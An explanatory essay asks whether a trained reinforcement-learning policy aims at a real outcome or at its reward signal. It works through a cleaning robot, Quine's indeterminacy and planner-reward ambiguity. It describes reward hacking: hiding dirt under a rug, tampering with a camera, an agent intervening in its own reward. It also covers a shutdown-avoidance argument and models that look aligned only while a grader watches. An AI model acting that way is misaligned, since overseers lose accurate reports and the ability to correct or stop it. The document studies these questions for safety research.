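# Whether there is a fact about what a trained AI policy aims at: outcomes, signals and the limits of training data

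## A policy, its outcome and its signal

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system acts, a scoring process gives the result a number, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score usually stands in for something the designers care about more. For example, a customer's rating may stand in for a useful answer, or a camera-based cleanliness score for a clean floor. As long as high scores and clean floors go together, a robot that has learned to produce clean floors has also learned to produce high scores, and its behaviour fits either description. Researchers in AI safety would like to know which of the two such a system aims at, since the answer seems to bear on what it will do when scores and floors disagree, but it is not obvious that there is always an answer.

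### How reward changes a policy

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a loop between an agent and an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, say a camera image, and picks an action. The environment then changes and produces a new observation. Each observation is a partial and sometimes noisy view of the state of the world, so the same picture of a door may come from any of several corridors. The *policy* is the function that maps what the agent has observed to what it does. In many robots, engineers write parts of that function by hand. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes some newer robots that use a single model, which learns to map sensory input directly to action.

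Such a model is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers that fix how strongly each unit acts on the next. Let θ be all the weights together and π_θ the policy they produce. Given an observation, π_θ returns a probability for every action. This definition does not include a goal. The textbook's statement that the agent's goal is to maximise the expected sum of rewards defines the problem for the training algorithm to solve, and is not a finding about any policy that training produces.

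A *reward* is the number the agent receives at a step, and an *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish. The *training distribution* is the range of situations that training episodes come from, such as particular rooms, lighting and kinds of dirt, together with how often each occurs.

A robot that starts from random weights blunders about at first. In the simplest family of methods, policy gradients, the algorithm lets it run one episode, records the actions, and adds up the rewards into a total G. It then works out, weight by weight, whether a small increase would have made the recorded actions more probable or less, and takes a small step:

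new θ = old θ + α · G · ∇ log π_θ(actions taken)

α sets the size of the step, and the last term is the direction in which the actions of that episode become more probable. The larger G is, the more the update raises their probability, and when G is zero the policy doesn't change. Versions used in practice subtract an average from G, so a worse-than-average episode makes its own actions less likely. Chatbots are trained in much the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a reward model, trained on people's preferences between answers, that scores what the chatbot writes. The update then makes the higher-scoring words more likely.

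So reward affects the weights only through the number G. The formula has no term for where that number came from or what the designers meant by it. Turner (2022) argues from this, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and does not give the agent an objective.

### The cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates many of the risks it discusses with a fictional office-cleaning robot. The robot's task is to bring the office into a certain state, but it can confirm that state only through imperfect perception, so its designers end up basing its reward on something like how few messes it sees. The robot might then close its eyes, or cover a mess with something it can't see through.

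In a simplified version of the case, a camera photographs the floor at the end of each episode, and a program called the *grader* classifies the picture and reports "clean" or "dirty". The robot gets a reward of 1 if the report is "clean" and 0 if it is "dirty". The clean floor is the *outcome* and the report is the *signal*. Training runs for 10,000 episodes. Some end with a clean floor and others, especially early on, with a dirty one, and the report is correct every time. The training rooms contain no rugs, and somebody wipes the camera lens each morning.

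Now take two reward functions:

- R_O = 1 if the floor is clean at the end of the episode, otherwise 0
- R_S = 1 if the report reads "clean", otherwise 0

In every training episode, the report matches the floor, reading "clean" when the floor is clean and "dirty" when it is dirty. R_O and R_S both give 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so they agree on all 10,000 episodes and on any total or average over them.

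Suppose the engineers train the robot twice, with the same starting weights and the same random numbers. In one run, the camera program issues the reward. In the other, an infallible inspector, whom the robot never observes, issues it after checking the actual floor. The first episode plays out identically in both runs and earns the same reward, so the update rule changes the weights in the same way. The second episode then starts from the same weights in both runs, and so does every later one, so the final weights are also the same. No examination of the finished robot could reveal whether its reward came from the floor or from the report. We therefore can't argue that the robot aims at the report because it was trained on the report, or that it aims at clean floors because it was trained on clean floors.

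Many different policies can give a robot a perfect training record. Training from different starting weights may produce a policy that behaves just as well in the training rooms but quite differently in a new kind of room. A single policy can also fit two reward functions.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) call the collection of fitting reward functions the *training-compatible goal set*. A reward function belongs to this set if, in every state the agent visited in training, the trained agent would take the action with the highest expected reward according to that function. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both belong. If the cleaning robot ends up cleaning its training rooms as well as possible, R_O and R_S both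 belong to its set, as do any number of stranger functions that match them in those rooms and assign arbitrary rewards elsewhere.

### The rug and the lens

R_O and R_S give different scores only in a *divergent situation*, where the signal does not match the outcome. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "distinguishing levels" for game levels of this sort. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues point out that sensory errors can make a reward higher or lower than it should be, and both errors can happen with the cleaning robot.

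In the rug case, the robot can push dirt under a rug. The camera then shows bare floor and the report reads "clean", though the dirt is still there. Putting the dirt in the bin would also get a "clean" report, but the bin is further away. In the lens case, the robot has cleaned the floor properly, but a smudge on the lens makes the grader report dirt. A robot is *outcome-directed* if it chooses the outcome over the signal when it can have only one, and *signal-directed* if it chooses the signal. In the last row of the table, the rug and the smudge are in the same room and the robot has time for only one plan.

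| Situation | Outcome-directed robot | Signal-directed robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rug | Carries the dirt to the bin (R_O = 1, R_S = 1) | Pushes the dirt under the rug (R_O = 0, R_S = 1) |
| Lens | Leaves the clean floor alone (R_O = 1, R_S = 0) | Works on the camera until the report changes (R_O = 1, R_S = 1) |
| Rug and smudged lens, time for one plan | Carries the dirt to the bin (R_O = 1, R_S = 0) | Uses the rug and wipes the lens (R_O = 0, R_S = 1) |

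The single cases are weaker tests than they look, because either robot might act the same way in them. Carrying dirt to the bin also earns the good report, so a signal-directed robot that put no value on saving effort might do it. Wiping the lens does the floor no harm, so an outcome-directed robot with spare time might do that too. The two aims require different actions only in the combined room. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) describes a cleaning robot that picks some of three rooms to clean, and shows that a proxy reward is open to hacking exactly when it and the true reward rank some pair of options in opposite orders. The combined room contains such a pair, since R_O ranks the bin above the rug and R_S ranks the rug above the bin. No two of the 10,000 training episodes form such a pair.

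A robot that has never encountered a rug might also do nothing sensible. This kind of failure shows incompetence and is not evidence about the robot's aims. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* addresses the problem by checking that policies which do badly on distinguishing levels still do well on ordinary ones, and that they score well by the proxy goal on the distinguishing levels.

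The labels in the table describe only choices. Turner likewise defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, and adds that such an agent need not explicitly represent reward.

It matters that the rug is new. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a simulation where the rug was available all through training. A robot moves on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin, and a cheap sensor counts the cells that do not read as dirty. Two hand-written policies got almost the same sensor score. One that covers dirt averaged 24.0 and one that bins it averaged 23.9, but the first disposed of nothing while the second disposed of 3.6 patches on average. A network that then learned from the sensor reward, plus neutral hints to speed up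 exploration, finished with a sensor score of 23 and no disposals. Outcome and signal differed in the training data, and R_O would have scored those episodes differently from R_S. The network's behaviour is what one would expect from a bad reward. The robot for which the rug is new poses a different problem, because its reward was never wrong.

For the same reason, the rug room is a fair test only of a *frozen policy*, one whose weights no longer change. If training continues there, the first push of dirt under the rug earns a reward of 1 and makes the next push more likely, so the test soon measures what the policy has learned in the rug room. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes an agent that keeps learning in this way. A magic box displays a number for how good the world is, a camera shows the number to the agent, and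 past rewards have matched both the box and the camera. The agent slips a sheet of paper with another number between them, finds that its reward follows the camera, and from then on pursues what the camera sees. In the academic version, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) find that an idealised agent may conclude that its designers wanted the reward itself, a conclusion that no observation could refute. Their agent is uncertain about its goal and keeps learning, whereas a frozen robot no longer learns, and it is the people watching who are uncertain about its goal.

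### A hidden fact, or no fact

Suppose those people have seen all 10,000 episodes but have not yet tried the rug. They say, "We cannot tell which it aims at." This could mean two things.

The remark may mean that the robot aims at one of the two but the record does not show which. Anyone who knew enough about the robot would know the answer. Philosophers call this kind of gap between evidence and fact *underdetermination*. The remark may instead mean that nothing about the robot makes one answer right and the other wrong, just as there is no fact about the colour of a character's eyes if the novelist never mentions it. Philosophers call this *indeterminacy*.

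Technical work tends to pick a reading without much argument. Krakovna and Kramar adopt the hidden-fact reading when they assume that the agent learns a goal in training and that this goal is selected by chance from the training-compatible set. They list this among their simplifying assumptions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) are more guarded in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their definition, an agent in a new environment "appears to optimize a different reward", which leaves the choice of reading open.

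Putting the robot in the rug room will show what it does there. A frozen policy already has a response to the rug room before anyone builds the room, since the policy is a function that gives an output for every input. But whether this response reveals an aim, constitutes one, or is only one more piece of behaviour depends on what a goal is, and people who agree on every fact about the robot's behaviour can still disagree about that.

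The two readings differ on what better tests could achieve. If there is a hidden fact about what the robot aims at, better-designed test rooms or tools for inspecting the network could in principle find it, and present ignorance is a reason to keep looking. If there is no such fact, no test of the robot as it stands will settle what it aims at, though tests may still help predict what it will do in particular rooms.

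Whether there is a hidden fact about a policy's aim also determines what a safety claim about motives means. On the hidden-fact reading, "This robot cares about clean floors and not about looking good" is a claim about the robot today. If true, it gives some reason to trust the robot in rooms where nobody has tried it. On the no-fact reading, it is at most shorthand for how the robot behaves across some range of rooms, and is only as well supported as the evidence about those rooms. Developers of language models already need to know which they mean. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test real models by changing what the models believe about their grader. They warn that an aligned policy and a reward-seeking one can look identical while a grader is watching. Training against bad behaviour may then change only a model's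 beliefs about what earns reward, they add, and leave its underlying preferences as they were. This warning makes sense only if models have underlying preferences that training can fail to change.

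## Underdetermination and indeterminacy

The hidden-fact and no-fact readings of the robot question differ over whether anything beyond the training record favours one aim over the other.

### The two definitions

A body of evidence *underdetermines* the choice between two incompatible hypotheses if it is compatible with both. Underdetermination is relative to the evidence, so more evidence may settle the choice. The choice is *indeterminate* if both hypotheses are compatible with all the facts, including facts nobody will ever know.

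If all the facts leave a question open, any evidence also leaves it open, because evidence is part of the facts. But evidence can leave a question open even when the facts settle it. For example, we can't tell from looking at a cup whether a coin under it shows heads or tails, though it does show one of them.

The list of "all the facts" has to describe the robot without using the disputed words, because including "the robot aims at clean floors" would assume an answer to the question. A. W. Moore's *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* develops a suitable restriction from the work of the American philosopher W. V. Quine. Two accounts are empirically equivalent if they are compatible with the same possible evidence, and physically equivalent if they are compatible with the same distributions of fundamental physical states. Accounts that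 are empirically but not physically equivalent are "merely underdetermined", because something in the world makes one true and the other false. Accounts that contradict each other but are physically equivalent are indeterminate. Moore adds that one of them may still be true, and admits that many readers will find this absurd, but the robot question requires only the weaker idea that the facts favour neither. For the robot, the physical facts include its weights, the program that runs them, the camera, the rooms and the whole history of training.

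### Quine's translators

In Quine's best-known example, from 1960, a translator arrives among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the translator writes "Lo, a rabbit". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* adds a second translator, who writes "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part". This translation fits equally well, since a part of a rabbit is in view whenever a rabbit is. Asking whether this gavagai is the same one as before wouldn't settle which translation is right, because the translators would first have to decide which native expression means "the same", and each could adjust that decision to keep their own translation.

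Quine (1970) complained in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* that readers took this example for the whole argument. His argument there begins with physics. Past observations don't settle physical theory, because a future observation may conflict with it. Past and future observations together don't settle it either, because some relevant events will go unobserved. Quine then imagines a list of every true report of an observable event, at every place and time, whether or not anyone observed it. Two physical theories, A and B, might contradict each other and both fit the entire list.

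Suppose a translator who accepts theory A meets a physicist who speaks an unknown language. The two can match their reports of what they both see. To translate the theoretical sentences, the translator has to guess how the language works, and tests a guess mainly by whether it gets the observation reports right. Because A and B agree about all observations, the translator may be able to read the physicist as believing either theory, with a few roundabout phrases either way. More experiments won't help, because A and B predict the same results, and neither will more questions, because the physicist answers in the same language and both readings fit the answers. Quine allows that one reading will sometimes be much simpler, or that both will be hopelessly clumsy. But where both work about equally well, he thinks the choice depends on which one the translator happened to find first.

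Quine insists that this is a further kind of openness, beyond that of physics. Even after the translator has accepted A, and with it a view about every particle in the physicist's brain, the question of what the physicist believes is still open. "The problem is not one of hidden facts", he writes, and he doubts that the question means anything.

The equivalence in these cases is much stronger than anything in the robot's training record. No possible situation contains a rabbit without rabbit parts, and no possible observation distinguishes A from B. But if someone puts a rug over dirt, the robot's report can be clean while the floor is not. Quine also holds that there are facts of physics that even a complete list of observations would not settle. So Quine, philosophy's best-known defender of indeterminacy, does not support the inference from "the training data fit both aims" to "there is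 no fact about the aim".

### Chomsky's objection

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected in 1969 that Quine had found nothing special about meaning. Every interesting theory goes beyond its evidence, he argued, including a theory of what somebody's sentences mean. If that doesn't stop physics from being about something real, it shouldn't stop linguistics either.

Peterson, in *Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination*, traces the later rounds of the exchange. Quine's side replies that facts make a theory in physics true or false, whether or not we can know them, but that there are no such facts in translation. The critics answer that there are, and that linguists study them. Quine's side responds that linguistics relies throughout on a notion of "meanings" that is itself suspect. By this point each side is assuming roughly what the other denies.

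Quine does have an independent reason, which is his physicalism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that either the physical facts fix the facts about a subject or the subject has no facts. There are facts about temperature, for example, because the average kinetic energy of the molecules fixes it. Quine argues that the physical facts do not fix meaning, because a speaker's dispositions to say yes or no to sentences are compatible with rival translations. This second step is the weak point, because it considers only behaviour. Quine held that observable behaviour contains all the physical facts that bear on translation, but someone who thinks that the brain matters too can accept everything he says about behaviour and still reject his conclusion. He answers that we may expect a distinct mechanism behind every genuine difference between mental states, but not behind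 every difference that ordinary talk about minds can express. That is a sensible warning, but it does not show that the mechanism is missing in any particular case.

The two men also disagreed about grammar, in a dispute closer to the case of the robot. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two schools in Denmark that teach English by different systems of rules. Both systems allow exactly the same sentences, and the pupils end up sounding alike. Both systems *fit* every pupil's speech, since fitting only requires describing the speech correctly. A system *guides* only the pupils who learned it, since guiding requires that the rules help cause the speech and, as Quine uses the word, that the speaker can state them. Both systems therefore fit the speech of native English speakers without guiding it. Chomsky believed in something between fitting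 and guiding, a system of rules that native speakers have in mind but can't state. If he is right, one of two grammars that fit equally well can be correct and the other wrong.

Quine did not rule this out. He asked what would count as evidence for it, and said that any such difference would have to show up somehow in what speakers are disposed to do. The same question arises for the robot. The reward functions R_O, which rewards a clean floor, and R_S, which rewards a "clean" report, both fit everything the robot did in training. The robot cannot state a rule, so a claim that R_O guides it and R_S does not is a claim of Chomsky's kind. This claim is easier to investigate in the robot than in a native speaker, because engineers can read and change every weight in the network, but they would still need to say what would count as evidence that R_O guides it.

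### From the training data to the weights

There are three gaps between the training data and a conclusion about what the robot aims at. The first is between the training data and the weights, the second is between the weights and what the robot does in rooms where it hasn't been tested, and the third is between the robot's goal and the whole of its behaviour and inner workings. People who say that training "doesn't determine the goal" may mean any of these.

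The training data merely underdetermines the robot's weights. Many different weight settings fit the data, but the trained robot has only one of them, stored in a file that anyone with access can open.

The goals that the record doesn't rule out make up what Krakovna and Kramar call the training-compatible goal set, G_T. It contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions are optimal in the states it visited in training.

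R_O and R_S both belong to it for a simple reason. Suppose that from every training state the finished robot reliably ends the episode with a clean floor and a "clean" report. Its actions then earn 1 according to R_O and 1 according to R_S. Neither function ever pays more than 1, so no other action could do better by either of them. (A reward function that pays zero everywhere also belongs, since all actions then tie for best.)

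If the robot sometimes fails, the proof must also assume that nothing the robot could do in the training rooms would make the report differ from the actual state of the floor. Suppose it could get a "clean" report by holding a picture of a clean floor up to the camera. In a room too dirty to clean in time, holding up the picture would be the best action under R_S. If the robot instead keeps scrubbing and fails, its action is not the best under R_S, so R_S drops out of the set. A failure in training can therefore provide evidence about the robot's aims that even many successes do not.

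Krakovna and Kramar use the fact that goals in G_T can differ in the rewards they give unvisited states to predict whether an agent will avoid shutdown. Suppose a new situation offers an action that shuts the agent down, along with n other states that it could reach and keep returning to. If a goal in G_T makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of one of the n states produces another goal in G_T, because the rewards in the training states haven't changed. Under this new goal, the agent does better by staying on, since it can collect the larger reward repeatedly. There are n such swaps, so for every goal that favours shutdown, at least n favour avoiding it. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, that the agent gives enough weight to later rewards, and that no training state is reachable from the new situation.

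This is a good example of how one can count the candidate goals even when the true one is hidden. Its weakness is the assumption that training selects among them at random, since most of the candidates have nothing to do with floors or reports.

### From the weights to the rug room

Suppose the engineers have switched training off and have the final weights. They still don't know what the robot will do with a rug, but the policy's response is already settled, just as the product of two long numbers is settled before anyone multiplies them.

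Many policies sample their actions, and then the weights fix a probability. If the network's output is 0.8 for the bin and 0.2 for the rug, nobody can say which the robot will choose next Tuesday, but the 0.8 itself is not in doubt. (A policy that keeps learning is another matter, since its weights depend on what happens to it next.)

Much of this ignorance is permanent. Even a camera with only 100 by 100 black or white pixels could produce 2^10,000 different images, a number with more than 3,000 digits, and no one will ever run the network on all of them. There may also be no short description of what the robot does with rugs. It might use the bin when the rug is red and the light is good, and the rug when it is grey and the room is dark. The robot's behavior is still determinate, because there is a fact about what it would do for each image, even if those facts follow no simple pattern.

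So no fact is missing in either of these two gaps. The training data can't show whether the robot aims at floors or reports, but it doesn't follow that there is no truth about its aim, because the training data aren't all the facts. The same reasoning would imply that there is no truth about the robot's weights or its behaviour in the rug room, and both conclusions are false. A fixed response in the rug room doesn't establish a fixed aim either.

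### From the complete policy to a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer a person's reward function from their actions. These methods usually assume that the person acts optimally, or nearly so, but real people make systematic mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer could infer the reward function and the mistakes together. They assume that the observer has perfect knowledge of the person's surroundings and policy, including the response to every possible input, so further observation could add nothing. Their basic results hold for any policy, including that of a trained AI.

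They split an agent into two parts, a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all the agent's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p maps R to π. To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. So the complete table of behaviour does not by itself rule out any reward function.

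The pairs that cause this problem can be quite ordinary. The planner −p does with R whatever p would do with −R, so −p applied to −R gives p(R), the same policy that p produces from R. A robot that plans perfectly for clean floors behaves in every room like a robot that wants dirty floors and always chooses the worst way to get them. In the table below, a robot in the room with both the rug and the smudged lens has time for only one plan and carries the dirt to the bin.

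| Planner | Reward function | Scores of the two plans | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest score | R_O | Bin 1, rug 0 | Bin |
| Picks the lowest score | −R_O | Bin −1, rug 0 | Bin |
| Follows a fixed rule and ignores scores | 0 everywhere | Bin 0, rug 0 | Bin |
| Picks the highest score but never considers rugs | R_S | Bin 0, rug 1 | Bin |

The last row matters most for the choice between outcome and signal. The robot counts as outcome-directed because of its choice, but it may be aiming at the report and fail to consider hiding dirt under the rug. Likewise, a robot that uses the rug may be aiming at a clean floor and mistake hidden dirt for removed dirt. We can therefore infer a robot's aim from its choice in the divergent room only if we already have a view about its planner.

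Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result with two familiar ambiguities. First, multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, changes neither the preferences nor the best behaviour, so this ambiguity is harmless. Second, two quite different reward functions may agree in one environment, but an observer can tell them apart by watching an optimal agent in enough other environments. Rug rooms resolve this second kind of ambiguity. The ambiguity between planner and reward is worse, since it can remain even after the observer has seen the agent in every environment.

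### Why simplicity does not choose

The natural response is that the pair with the minus signs is silly and we should choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann test this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

Any compatible pair contains enough information to produce the policy, because one only has to apply p to R. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Now take the policy and build three pairs out of it:

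- the planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a greedy planner, which takes whatever action pays most at once, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else
- the same two with a minus sign in front of each

Each takes only a few extra lines of code, so all three are close to the minimum. None is an explanation anyone would want; in the second, for example, the agent's goal is to do whatever it does.

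The pair we would call reasonable is at best as simple as these. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, arguing from examples, that for people it is more complex. A faithful account of human bias would have to include, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts what a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. A robot that cleans perfectly may have no such biases, so R_O with a perfect planner could be about as short as any other pair. But the opposite pair, which combines a reward for dirty floors with a planner that minimizes reward, is longer only by two minus signs, and a preference for short programs cannot strongly favor either pair over so small a difference.

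The argument depends on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the favoured pair could have a one-character name and every other pair an enormously long one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as flipping a sign or finding a maximum. Simplicity still fails as a way to choose a pair if running time counts as well as length. It also fails if planner and reward must be about equally complex, because that rule excludes the three pairs above but allows mixtures that use one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

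### Assumptions that do choose

An assumption about the planner can help tell R_O from R_S where simplicity cannot. A common one is *noisy rationality*, under which an agent picks each plan with a probability proportional to e raised to the plan's value. In the room with the rug and the smudge, a noisily rational robot that aims at R_O takes the bin with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. One that aims at R_S takes it with probability 0.27. Each trip to the bin therefore multiplies the odds of R_O over R_S by e, about 2.7, and ten trips in ten such rooms multiply them by about 22,000.

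Now let the planner be uncertain as well. The probability of the behaviour given a reward function is a sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) · P(p)

Suppose observers think a noisily perverse planner, which favours low scores as strongly as the rational one favours high scores, is just as likely as a noisily rational one. Then ten trips to the bin have probability ½ · 0.73^10 + ½ · 0.27^10 whether the robot aims at R_O or R_S. The same trips that gave odds of 22,000 to one no longer favour either goal, because P(p) has changed, and observers cannot derive P(p) from the behaviour.

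Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points *normative assumptions* because they include a view about what counts as approximately rational. They argue that people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what someone wants and where that person goes wrong. Assuming that an agent is competent at getting what it wants rules out the perverse planner. Assuming that the agent has particular biases, such as short-sightedness, lets an observer estimate those biases and the agent's preferences together.

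The engineers can gather some evidence about whether the robot has the suspected blind spot, rather than just assume an answer. They can build a room where a rug lies crumpled over the only path to the bin, so that a clean floor and a clean report both require moving it. If the robot moves the rug there, the blind-spot explanation can be kept only in a stranger form, in which the robot fails to consider rugs just when a rug would help it deceive the camera. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem guarantees that some planner of this kind always exists, but it gives no reason to believe that the robot has one.

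### Looking inside the planner

The theorem takes a policy as its input, and a policy describes a system's behaviour but not its internal workings. So the theorem proves that complete behaviour underdetermines the goal, not that the goal is indeterminate. Armstrong and Mindermann write of a "true decomposition" that the observer cannot pick out, which implies that there is a fact hidden from the observer.

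In an appendix they show how looking inside an agent might help us work out what it wants. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been playing as if he had that pair. Alice calls. She might want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she might want to charm Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Now suppose we can read the program she runs. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. It seems we could then infer what she wants from her program, even though we couldn't infer it from the call.

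Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest. The variables in a trained network are unnamed numbers, so someone has to argue that a particular number represents the chance of winning or the state of the floor.

Some pairs of goal descriptions can't be told apart even by looking inside the system. Suppose engineers find a circuit in the robot that gives every plan a number and passes on the plan with the largest. They say it scores floors by cleanliness and picks the cleanest. Someone else could say it scores floors by dirtiness but records the scores with the sign reversed, so the robot always picks the plan it likes least. Both descriptions fit the robot's internals and everything it will ever do. This is a good candidate for indeterminacy about goals, if there is any. Nearly everyone will prefer the first description because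 it makes the robot successful at something. If having a goal partly consists in being disposed to bring it about, the second description is wrong and the facts settle the matter. If interpreting systems as successful is only a convenient habit, the facts don't decide between the two.

A tie of this sort would be harmless in practice, since both descriptions predict the same behaviour in every room. R_O and R_S are not tied in this way, because they predict different behaviour in the rug room once the engineers hold the planner fixed. To make them tie, someone has to alter the planner as well, for example by giving it a blind spot for rugs. Such a blind spot, unlike a reversed sign, may be something the engineers can look for in the network. Still, this does not show that every robot has one aim or the other. If a robot uses the bin in some rug rooms and the rug in others, and no blind spot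 explains the difference, the engineers may have a full account of its behaviour and circuits but no agreed way to read a goal from them. Saul Kripke's argument about rule-following raises a similar doubt about people. If goal reductionists are right that talk of goals only sorts and summarises behaviour, there may be no further fact about the robot's goal to find.

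## What reward puts into a policy

The training record fits both R_O and R_S, but training also shaped the robot's weights through ten thousand updates. Each update acted on whatever the network was computing in that episode. If the updates produced mechanisms for one aim and not the other, that history could settle which aim the robot has, even though the record fits both. The usual starting point for this idea is Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*.

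### What an update strengthens

Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which don't build a model of the environment for planning. His first example is a person eating pizza. The taste releases reward in the brain, and a process called *credit assignment* makes the thoughts that led to the bite more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts might include "the pizza shop is nearby" and "raise the slice to my mouth", neither of which is about reward. If the person had instead been thinking "this pizza will activate my reward circuitry", the bite would have strengthened that thought, and with enough repetition the person might come to care about reward for its own sake.

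Turner proposes calling reward a "cognition-updater", because the ordinary word suggests something anyone would want. He imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a can. While the AI picks up trash, its network is processing images of trash, so the update from the button press strengthens rules like "if trash is in the centre of view, grab it". Suppose the AI later learns that the button causes the updates. Pressing it would make the AI more likely to press it again, but that gives the AI a reason to press it only if the AI already cares about such updates.

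In a typical successful episode, the cleaning robot's network detects dark patches on the floor, steers the robot towards them and makes it carry the dirt to the bin. If no part of the network predicted the grader's report, the update could not have strengthened any mechanism for doing so.

The first version of the essay made the stronger claim that agents which don't think about reward before they get it will not become reward optimizers, because the update would have no thoughts about reward to reinforce. Turner withdrew this claim in November 2022, and the robot example shows why he had to. The robot starts from random weights, with no dirt detector, and training builds one through small changes. If updates can build a dirt detector from random weights, they can in principle build a report predictor too. Turner still thinks updates tend to extend the concepts a network already has, because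 that is easier than building new ones. Similarly, someone who runs from wolves may learn from one frightening bear to run from large furry animals. This is plausible, but he supports it with examples, not measurements.

### The selection argument

Turner uses evolution to answer the objection that training, because it keeps whatever earns high reward, must eventually produce something that pursues reward. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of gene copies that an organism and its relatives pass on, but did not produce creatures that aim at it. So selecting for something does not guarantee a result that pursues it, though one counterexample doesn't show how often the inference fails.

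His other answer applies directly to the robot. Suppose an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object. Selecting for reward then selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for reaching the goal. More generally, it selects equally for meeting every condition that is necessary and sufficient for reward during training.

During training, the robot gets the same G whether its policy aims at a clean floor or a "clean" report, so the update rule can't favor one aim over the other. In rooms with nowhere to hide dirt, a policy that only aimed to remove dark patches from view would do equally well.

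Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward. These proofs don't favour R_S over R_O, because in the training rooms a policy that is optimal for R_S is also optimal for R_O. Turner also objects that the proofs don't apply to real agents, because they assume an agent that tries everything, including drugs on the far side of the world.

All this depends on the outcome and the signal matching exactly. Critics of the essay point out that real graders make mistakes, often ones that a system can learn to exploit. If raters slightly prefer confident answers, a chatbot that works out what raters like will consistently get slightly more reward than one that tries to be right, and selection will favour it. This is a good objection to optimism about chatbots, but it does not apply to the robot, whose reports were correct in every episode.

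### Whether the training history breaks the tie

Reward cannot favour either aim while the two coincide. Each update still altered particular weights, so the finished robot chooses its actions by particular computations. It takes a further argument to show that there is therefore a fact about which aim the robot has.

Some simple mathematics shows how a training history could break the tie. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a policy as a mixture of fixed component policies:

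π_w = w₁π₁ + w₂π₂ + … + w_Nπ_N

Each share w_i depends on an adjustable number η_i, with w_i proportional to e raised to η_i. If component i earns an average reward r_i in training, and the mixture as a whole earns R̄, gradient ascent changes η_i at the rate

dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − R̄)

A component therefore grows faster if it earns more than average, and also if the policy already uses it a lot. Now take two components that both earn the highest reward, r*. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

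d(η₁ − η₂)/dt = (w₁ − w₂)(r* − R̄)

As long as the mixture still contains something worse, R̄ is below r*, and the component that started ahead pulls further ahead.

Suppose the untrained robot follows a floor-cleaning pattern in 20% of episodes, follows a report-chasing pattern in 10%, and does something useless in the other 70%. The first two patterns always earn a reward of 1, and the useless one earns 0. By the time the robot earns the reward in 99% of episodes, the equations give the floor pattern a share of about 92.5% and the report pattern about 6.5%. The ratio between them has grown from 2 to 1 to about 14 to 1, although both earn the same reward. If the starting shares were swapped, the report pattern would end up with about 92.5% instead.

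Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) applies the same mathematics to "aligned" and "misaligned" patterns that act alike in training and differently elsewhere. Runs with different starting mixtures of these patterns have identical success curves in training but behave differently in new situations. Chance also affects the outcome, because real training estimates the gradient from a limited sample of episodes. When two patterns start equally strong, the first few samples can decide which one takes over, especially with small batches and large steps. Two engineers could therefore train copies of the same untrained robot, changing only the random numbers, and end up with robots that have opposite habits in the rug room.

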